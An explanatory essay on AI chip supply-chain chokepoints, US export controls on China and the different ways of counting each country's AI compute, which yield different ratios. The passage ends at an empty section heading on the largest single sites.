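# Compute chokepoints and the belief that a national lead in AI can be held

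## Compute, export controls and relative gains: the basic ideas

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the stock of chips that supplies it. A small number of firms in the United States and a few friendly countries control essential steps in making the most advanced chips. Since October 2022 the US government has used that position to limit China's access to these chips, in the belief that a country that leads in compute can lead in AI and stay ahead.

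The belief that a country can hold a lead in AI is a little surprising, because AI is mostly software, and software is hard to keep to oneself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy the first two at almost no cost. Once people have downloaded a paper describing a new algorithm, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

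Chips are what economists call rival and excludable goods. They are rival because nobody else can use the capacity that one user's program occupies, and excludable because whoever holds a chip can shut a user out, if need be by unplugging it. They are also physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and connect to a power supply, and large stocks of them are conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Talent is very hard to count, since citation records are a poor guide to what a researcher can do. So a lead in chips looks like something a state can count and guard, while little else in AI does. It is less obvious that holding the chips amounts to holding the lead in AI.

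### What developers do with compute

Developers train a model by passing very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word. Running the finished model to answer a question or write a program is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that a training run takes, but a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people, so inference uses a large amount of compute in total.

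Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments to find out which ideas are worth a full training run. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference for around one billion users on the other. Epoch AI also compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that the final training runs that produce released models took only a small share of each company's spending on research and development compute.

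A developer with too few chips may still train one good model, so outsiders may see a strong model even though the developer has to limit its experiments and serve fewer users. The Chinese company DeepSeek was probably in that position in early 2025. Its models scored well on standard tests, but after releasing R1, it had to restrict outside developers' access to the model. The likely reason was that DeepSeek lacked the compute to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

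More compute has also tended to produce better models. Researchers have measured this trend in scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developers add compute, data and weights. The error follows a power law, which means roughly that halving it always requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Going from ten units of compute to a hundred helps about as much as going from one to ten, so the ratio between two rivals' compute matters more than the difference.

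Prediction error doesn't directly measure useful skill. Performance on a particular task can stay flat for a long time and then jump, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same compute. Developers have still invested heavily in scaling. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

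### Counting chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Chips differ considerably in speed, so a simple count would treat an old chip as equal to one several times as fast.

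The usual remedy is to convert every stock of chips into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, bases the conversion on 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic now common in AI. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at these operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. With one million H100-equivalents, a developer could carry out dozens of training runs at the same time, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

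In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Running all of it takes over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

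The unit is rough because it rests on chips' specifications, and their performance in real use can differ. Over one recent year the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's estimate, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The numbers of chips are also estimates, which Epoch AI pieces together from company accounts, analysts and press reports. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. An error of that size might erase a lead of three to two, though not a lead of ten to one.

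### Licences and chokepoints

An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or services may go to certain countries or users. Most exports need no licence. Whether a particular one does depends on what the item can do, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Suppose a dealer in a third country buys servers containing advanced American AI chips and wants to resell them to a company in China. The dealer needs an American licence because US rules cover re-export from other countries as well as the first sale from the United States. If the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security refuses the licence, the resale is illegal. The National Law Review observes that whether a deal with a foreign partner involving sensitive technology can go ahead often depends on the licence.

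Refusing to sell a product only hurts a buyer who can't get it elsewhere. If ten countries sold equally good chips, an American ban would do little beyond costing American firms some sales. This is why chokepoints matter. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that so few suppliers control that whoever governs them can deny the product to others. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) did much to popularize the term in this debate with *Weaponized interdependence*. They argue that many global networks come to send most of their traffic through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can shut its adversaries out. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. In 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

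The clearest example of a chokepoint in chipmaking is extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method of printing the finest chip patterns. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling one to China's leading chipmaker. The United States can therefore use a chokepoint outside its territory, as long as the ally that governs it cooperates.

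Cutting off chips works more slowly than cutting off payments. A bank that loses SWIFT can no longer send messages through it, whereas export controls leave a data centre with the chips it already has. But the world's stock of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if no chip ever wore out. A country that kept its existing chips but could neither import nor make new ones would soon have a much smaller share of the world's compute.

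### Relative and absolute gains

A state's absolute gains are what it gets from an arrangement, and its relative gains are what it gets compared with a rival. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) gives the example of a deal that brings one state 25 units of something and its partner 60. The first state accepts if it looks only at its own payoff, since 25 is better than nothing, but refuses if it looks only at the gap, because it would end up 35 units behind.

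When an American firm sells AI chips to a Chinese developer, the firm earns money and the developer gets compute, so both countries gain in absolute terms. The US government may still give up its country's gain and block the sale with an export control if it thinks the compute would help China more than the money would help the United States.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave the classic explanation of this behavior in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He belongs to the realist school of international relations, which starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states or enforces their promises. A partner may later become an enemy, so a state has to worry about what the partner will do with a larger share of the gains. Grieco concluded that states will turn down or abandon cooperation that brings them large absolute gains if they expect others to gain more.

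That is too strong as a general rule. Lieshout points out that it ignores what happens if there is no deal, since a state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally profits far more. Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, showed that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. Accounts of AI as a contest between the United States and China therefore describe the setting in which concerns about relative gains matter most. But the weight a government puts on the gap can change, and may depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to catch up.

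### The chain of reasoning

The case for holding a national lead in AI combines these ideas. A few suppliers control essential steps in making advanced chips. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly how much compute each country has, and governments with authority over the suppliers can deny chips to a rival. A rival that can neither buy the chips nor soon learn to make them will stay behind, so the lead should last. If it does, it is worth competing for, even if that means giving up trade and agreements that would benefit both sides.

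The argument assumes that a lead in AI is valuable and that compute secures it. The American and Chinese governments seem to agree on the first point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), top leaders in both countries see semiconductors and AI as critical to economic competitiveness, national security and global leadership. The role of compute is more contestable. AI Frontiers traces the American focus on AI chips to officials' growing awareness of scaling laws. If those laws held, access to the best chips would be an important precondition for developing and deploying AI at scale. But a country can have a large lead in chips and only a small one in AI. AI Frontiers judged that the United States was in this position in mid-2025, when the controls had left China a marginal producer of AI chips but standard tests showed no significant gap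 between Chinese and American models.

The last step, from a lasting lead to a gap worth fighting over, differs from the others because it concerns what governments want. Officials could accept every claim about the chips and still prefer to sell them for the income, or to reach an agreement with the rival on how both will use AI.

### What wears the lead away

Smuggling is the most direct threat to the lead. It gets chips to the rival despite the licence requirement, and it also makes the count of chips less reliable because smugglers do not report their shipments.

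A developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over a network, usually through a cloud company. This is called remote access. Renting is common. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Even an accurate count of the chips in each country can therefore be misleading about who is able to use them. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain that remained open to China.

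The argument depends on China's own chip production, since a chokepoint is of little use once the rival has a substitute. Building up that production is slow, but the controls give Chinese firms a reason to hurry. AI Frontiers described the speed at which China could expand production as the most important uncertainty about the controls.

The last of the four, algorithmic efficiency, does not involve getting more chips. It is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and it has been improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, though some of that comes from better hardware. These savings do not close the gap by themselves, because the leader benefits too, but they make it cheaper for a follower to reach the level the leader has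 already passed. A follower can also see which of the leader's ideas worked and, as Epoch AI argues, skip much of the costly experimentation behind them. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires access to the leader's model but not to the leader's chips.

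## Where the supply chain for AI chips narrows

Nvidia's B300, one of the leading AI chips of 2025, depends on firms in at least five countries. Some steps in making it have many suppliers, and others have only one. How much of the chip supply a state can deny to a rival depends on where the sole suppliers are and which governments have authority over them.

### From a design to a server

Engineers at Nvidia, in California, describe what the chip's circuits should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the description into a layout of about 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the arithmetic, and checks it for faults. Nobody could draw such a layout by hand. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated suppliers are at each layer of the AI industry and found that three firms sell 74% of this software. Two of them, Synopsys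 and Cadence, are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, is German-owned but grew out of an American company. American export rules can therefore cover most of the market, though enforcement may come late. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021.

American firms also lead in designing the chips, but the size of their lead depends on what is counted. Akimitsu cites analysts' estimates that one firm, which can only be Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at a little over 60%. Stanford's total includes the chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres, which probably explains much of the difference.

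None of these designers owns a factory that could make its chips. They send the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for almost every leading AI chip. TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds up the circuits layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the material below. Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and the finest layers need EUV machines. Only ASML makes these machines, and it is under Dutch jurisdiction. Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive chemical and the machines that apply it.

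Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 report and may be out of date. Stanford HAI notes that TSMC's U.S. expansion began operating in 2025.

A fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, make essentially all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory rose from about half of the component cost of leading American AI chips in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. By then all three suppliers had effectively sold out. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for its EUV machines.

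The processor and the memory still have to be joined into one component. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them, so chipmakers use a kind of advanced packaging that TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the two side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC also does about 90% of this work.

Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. The same four firms used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, because makers of phones and PCs buy those too. An AI firm could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, but to get more packaging it had to wait for TSMC to expand. TSMC expanded during 2025, and memory became the bottleneck. A shortage like this differs from a chokepoint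 because it can end within a year or two while the supplier's position stays as strong as before. For example, ASML would still be the only source of EUV machines even if it had plenty in stock.

Assemblers then mount the finished chips on boards, add ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling, and connect the servers with fibre-optic cable. Many companies can do this, and Taiwanese contract manufacturers do much of it.

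### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. HBM has three suppliers, and the largest has about 57% of the market. If the other two have 22% and 21%, the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, which is the value Akimitsu reports. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which for HBM is about 2.4.

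Akimitsu's figures, as of July 2026, rise steeply from the models that people use towards the physical inputs.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
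| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

The figures vary in quality. The model-use figure comes from one service, OpenRouter, on a single day. The packaging figure, 8,100, is the square of one supplier's 90% share, because Akimitsu includes only suppliers named in the data. If a single rival did all the remaining work, the index would be 8,200.

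The index for gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in small amounts, is calculated by country, and the others in the table by firm. Country is often the more useful unit for export controls because a government can bind every firm in its jurisdiction. The two South Korean memory makers together have a little under 80% of the HBM market, so the index by country would be about 6,600. Switching from firms to countries makes a much larger difference for the developers of leading AI models. Akimitsu gives an index of around 490 by firm in 2025 but about 5,500 by country in 2026, since nearly all of the developers are American or Chinese.

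A high score doesn't by itself give a supplier power. As Akimitsu acknowledges, a supplier with a large share may be unable to exploit it if others can enter the market easily or if the buyer is also powerful. Gallium and EUV machines have almost the same score, but the main supplier of gallium would be far easier to replace. Gallium occurs in trace amounts in the ores that refiners turn into alumina. Western firms refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium, though they could by adding equipment to existing plants. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. China's position, which it has used against the United States, therefore owes more to low prices than to a skill that others lack.

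Price matters very little to the buyer in such a case. If gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.1%. But if the factory can't get the gallium it needs, it can't make the chip at all. Akimitsu concludes that the main danger from this kind of chokepoint is losing the input rather than paying more for it.

### How concentration becomes a power to deny

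The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of trade as a source of power, with Nazi Germany's trade in southeastern Europe as a leading case. A small country may do most of its trade with a large one that barely depends on it. The large country can then demand political favours for continuing the trade, because stopping it would ruin only the small country. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", by which a state uses trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases to reliable partners. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian writing at interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to become self-sufficient in semiconductors.

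In the 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman wrote that his earlier argument had neglected the dependent country's response. Escaping the dependence is among that country's most urgent concerns, while the dominant country has many others and may not work as hard to prevent the escape.

Hirschman looked at the relationship between two trading partners. Farrell and Newman look at whole networks, in which a third country's firms may be the ones that matter. They describe a chokepoint effect, which is the power to cut others off from a hub, and a panopticon effect, which is the power to learn what others are doing from what passes through it. The panopticon effect is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard can watch every inmate. Before the First World War, for example, London's position in trade, finance and insurance let British military planners see where strategic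 goods were going and how they might interrupt them.

To use either effect, a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and laws that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman argue that on the internet, the United States had the legal means to demand information from American companies but not to make them cut off other countries. For chips, it has the legal means to do both. Export-control law allows it to block sales, and in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule to help foundries and packaging firms comply with the controls on advanced chips. To comply, a foundry has to find out what it is making and for whom, which is information a government would want if it were counting a rival's chips.

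The theory only partly fits chips. Farrell and Newman tested it on bank messaging and the internet, where a network becomes more useful to each member as others join, and mentioned supply chains only as a likely further case. ASML and TSMC owe their positions mainly to skill and scale rather than to this network effect, so how long the chokepoints last depends on how quickly others can acquire the same skill. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, also defines the concept as a way to gain a bargaining advantage, but a state that wants to keep a lead in AI would have to go on refusing the chips even if the rival offered something good in return.

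American law applies outside the United States largely through the foreign direct product rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under American export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. For example, a South Korean firm that makes memory in South Korea, on a machine that embodies listed American technology, may need an American licence to sell it to a Chinese chip designer, even though no American takes part in the sale and nothing leaves the United States.

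The rule can cover so much because nearly every advanced chip plant contains machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A foreign manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk losing access to those machines, so the rule itself relies on a chokepoint. The US government extended it in 2020 to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added versions targeting the ability to produce advanced chips, along with controls on HBM. Hamamoto (2026) counts 11 types of the rule and describes exceptions for shipments from Japan in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese companies.

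### Why denial needs allies

Even if the United States can regulate a sale between two foreign firms, it may still need other countries' help. American officials can't easily inspect a factory in the Netherlands or question its staff. A foreign firm can also redesign a product to remove American technology, and it has more reason to do so each time the rule expands. Farrell and Newman expect that states which share control of the hubs may have to coordinate before any of them can use that control.

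Each of four governments has authority over something that China would otherwise be able to buy:

- The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, including the older deep-ultraviolet machines that China can use in place of EUV.
- Japan has lithography firms of its own, such as Nikon, as well as the chemicals and coating machines.
- Taiwan has authority over TSMC, which could make advanced chips for Chinese designers.
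- South Korea has the two largest shares of HBM production, or close to it. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American restrictions closed off the market.

A refusal to cooperate with export controls would weaken them more at some of these steps than at others. If TSMC resumed selling advanced chips to Chinese designers, China would gain compute for as long as the sales lasted. If ASML sold China EUV machines, China could keep making chips with them after the sales stopped, at least until the machines needed parts and service.

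The US government has negotiated terms with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment, but the Congressional Research Service reports that differences in controls and licensing remain. Allies' laws also differ. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, treat legal authority as a separate problem from willingness, because a government may agree with Washington and still need the authority to impose a matching control. Allies may also be unwilling. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and applied them to foreign companies, France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

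### Why lithography and fabrication are slow to copy

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the best deep-ultraviolet machines, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine has to use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. The machine produces the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 a second, and heating each one until it glows in the extreme ultraviolet.

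ASML worked on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography from the late 1990s, and chipmakers began using it in mass production only around 2019. ASML depends on two German firms, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser. Its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, which gives the US government some direct authority over the machine. Someone who took an EUV machine apart would learn what the components do, but would still have to find out how to make them.

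Making good chips takes production experience as well as the machines. A leading chip goes through more than a thousand processing steps, and a fault at almost any of them can spoil it. If there were exactly a thousand steps and each independently succeeded 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of the chips would work. If each step succeeded 99.99% of the time, about 90% would work. Engineers find these small improvements by processing wafers and tracing what went wrong, and TSMC has the most wafers to learn from because it receives most of the world's orders for leading chips.

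A newcomer therefore starts with higher costs and worse chips, which makes it hard to win the orders that would let it improve. Stanford HAI describes the barriers as decades of expertise, specialized equipment and a lot of capital. A government can supply the capital and guarantee the orders, as China is now trying to do for its chipmakers, but the chipmakers still have to learn the engineering. The difficulty of copying these steps is good evidence that a lead in chipmaking lasts for years, but not that it lasts for decades.

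### Data centres and electricity

Building a data centre involves no comparable chokepoint. It requires land, cooling, network connections and a great deal of power, which many firms in many countries can provide. The United States has by far the most data centres, with 5,427 in 2025 against 449 in China, by the count that Stanford HAI uses. That count is a poor measure of compute because it treats a small server hall and a huge AI campus as equal. Hosting the most data centres also doesn't stop anyone else from building them.

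Electricity also constrains the United States. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips could draw about 11.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and that AI data centres needed about 29.6 gigawatts, including cooling, networking and other equipment. According to figures Akimitsu collects, American electricity generation grew by only about 11% between 2020 and 2025, from 4,007 to 4,430 terawatt-hours. A typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build.

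Electricity shortages are often local. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a country can have enough electricity overall while a particular region lacks the lines and substations to deliver it. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the grid's capacity, some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Data centre developers can avoid some of these constraints by building elsewhere or generating their own power, options that a firm without access to EUV machines doesn't have.

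China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with roughly 50 in the United States. Most of the Chinese addition was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity, but the difference in output is still very large. China also makes most of the world's solar panels, so the United States has no obvious way to slow the construction. Plentiful electricity lets Chinese operators use chips that need more energy for each calculation, provided they can get enough of them.

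## How a national lead in compute is measured

Sastry and colleagues list four properties that distinguish compute from the other inputs to AI. It is detectable and excludable because chips are physical objects, and quantifiable because chips have published speeds that anyone can add up. Its supply chain is also concentrated, so a count can start with the records of a few companies.

The other inputs lack a good unit. The number of researchers is a poor guide to their talent. Data comes in words or bytes, but a second copy of the same text adds almost nothing, and a small set of problems solved by experts may help a model more than a huge collection of web pages. Algorithms have no obvious unit. Researchers can measure how much compute a method saves only if they know about it, and companies keep many of their best methods secret. A laboratory could double its algorithmic efficiency without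 outsiders noticing, but a doubling of its chips would be much harder to hide.

Published figures for the American lead in compute range from about twofold to more than tenfold, mostly because they measure different things.

### Four ways to count

Most estimates start with chip sales, because the main designers are listed companies that publish accounts. Suppose a designer reports $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in one quarter, and analysts think the average chip sold for $30,000. The designer then sold about 400,000 chips. If each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, as Nvidia's B200 is, the quarter added about a million H100-equivalents to the world's stock. In practice, designers rarely report revenue for each chip model, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split.

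Epoch AI counts chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. It leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, so its total for China is a little too low. Some of the counted chips may not be running yet, because data centres need time to install them. Sales totals also don't show which country has the chips.

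The next step is to divide the total among the buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does this using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and studies of the largest data centres. It estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, so Google had nearly five times as much as all of them combined.

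The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI notes that this count tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them. The distinction affects a comparison between countries only when the owner and user are from different countries, as when a Chinese firm rents chips from an American one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate estimate of what the leading developers use.

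An owner's nationality is also a poor guide to where the chips are. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. It links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions but finds only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, it finds one position held by the country's companies and four on its territory. The report warns that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia, for example, the US government can regulate the chips and the Malaysian government can cut off the electricity.

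Epoch AI uses customs records to count compute by location, adding each country's imports of AI chips to its domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

This method can be very misleading because customs officers record goods in broad categories. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reasons that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes around 10% at home, so it should import about 15% of world production. But the country reports only about $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world's total. Many chips arrive inside phones, computers and servers, which customs officers put in other categories. Anyone counting AI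 chips therefore has to track the trade in servers too, and infer from their price which chips are probably inside.

Importing and exporting countries sometimes record different values for the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would place most of these servers in Malaysia instead of China.

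The last method is to list data centres one at a time, using satellite images, permits and company announcements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this for large clusters, meaning groups of AI chips connected so they can work on one task. It found about 75% of the listed performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI gives the same split for May 2025 and notes that Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in supercomputing, now have only marginal shares.

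A list like this is informative about the sites on it but leaves out most chips. The 2025 dataset covered only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a later database that tracked 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of what chip designers had delivered worldwide. Chinese sites are especially hard to find. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese totals as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

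### Why published gaps disagree

Some comparisons use measures other than chip counts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures the power capacity of all data centres, building by building. Its figure is in the last row below, after three from Epoch AI.

| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners only) | Just over 5% | About 14 |
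| AI compute by location | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Known AI clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Power capacity of all data centres | 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | About 2.3 |

The ratio by power is so low because it includes buildings that store files or run websites, and because it counts a megawatt the same whatever chips it powers. China also has many half-empty data centres. This row can help a government judge how fast China could install AI chips if it had them, but it is close to useless as a measure of the current lead in AI compute.

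Smuggled chips probably explain much of the gap between 5% by owner and 10% by location. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about 3% of the world's stock. The ownership count leaves these chips out, but a count by location will include at least those that appear in Chinese customs records. The rest of the gap may come from errors in either estimate or from their different dates.

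A country's measured share of compute depends heavily on the date, because the world total is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so it doubles every seven months. The stock at the end of 2025 was therefore about twice the stock in May. If China had held 15% in May and added nothing after that, it would have ended the year with about 7.5%. It did add chips, but Nvidia's official exports to China paused during the year after the United States tightened its controls, and Epoch AI reports that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

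The cluster figure is also not based on a random sample of clusters. Missing Chinese sites would make the American lead look too large. But the list also omits sites where American cloud companies have millions of chips, which makes the lead look too small. The second error is probably larger, since the ownership count gives a much higher ratio, but the difference in dates makes it hard to be sure.

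Authors often quote a single ratio without these details. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China, but he doesn't say whether he is counting chips located in each country or chips owned by each country's companies. The figure matches Epoch AI's count by location. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) quotes a fivefold gap based on Epoch AI's shares, then a possible tenfold gap in high-performance clusters from the research organisation RAND. Someone reading these figures in order might conclude that the lead was rising and falling, or that the experts were guessing.

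Tao also reports a figure from the 2025 China Computing Power Conference, which put China's AI compute in June 2025 at 788 EFLOPS, or 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second. An H100 can do about 990 trillion, so this is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's ownership estimate is almost the same, at just over 5% of about 20 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two estimates used different evidence, but it could be partly luck, since it's unclear whether the Chinese figure includes smuggled or unused chips.

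### One stock, four ratios

A simplified example shows how much the choice of count matters. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which American companies bought 16 million, Chinese companies 1 million, and companies in other countries 3 million. The American companies keep 2 million of theirs in data centres abroad and rent 0.5 million of those to Chinese developers. Dealers in third countries have smuggled 0.7 million of the 3 million bought there into China. The remaining chips stay in their owners' countries and are used by people from those countries.

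The figures for the total, Chinese purchases and smuggled chips are close to Epoch AI's estimates. The other numbers are invented, though Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds.

| What is counted | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by recorded owner | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Chips by recorded location | 14 | 1 | 14 |
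| Chips by actual location, with smuggled chips | 14 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| Chips by user, with smuggled and rented chips | 15.5 | 2.2 | 7.0 |

The American lead falls by more than half across the rows, even though only the method of counting changes. Nearly all of the fall comes from the Chinese column. Moving 0.5 million chips from the American total to the Chinese total hardly affects the first but raises the second by almost a third. The ratio is therefore sensitive to errors in the Chinese total, which is the harder of the two to measure. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Using those values in the third row would give ratios of about 11 and 5.

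Which row to use depends on the question. To estimate how much compute they could cut off, American officials need a separate figure for rented chips, since the US government could stop the rentals but can't recover chips already in China. To judge what Chinese developers can train this year, they need the total by user. No public source gives that total for all of China, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates also exclude compute rented outside China.

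### The largest single sites

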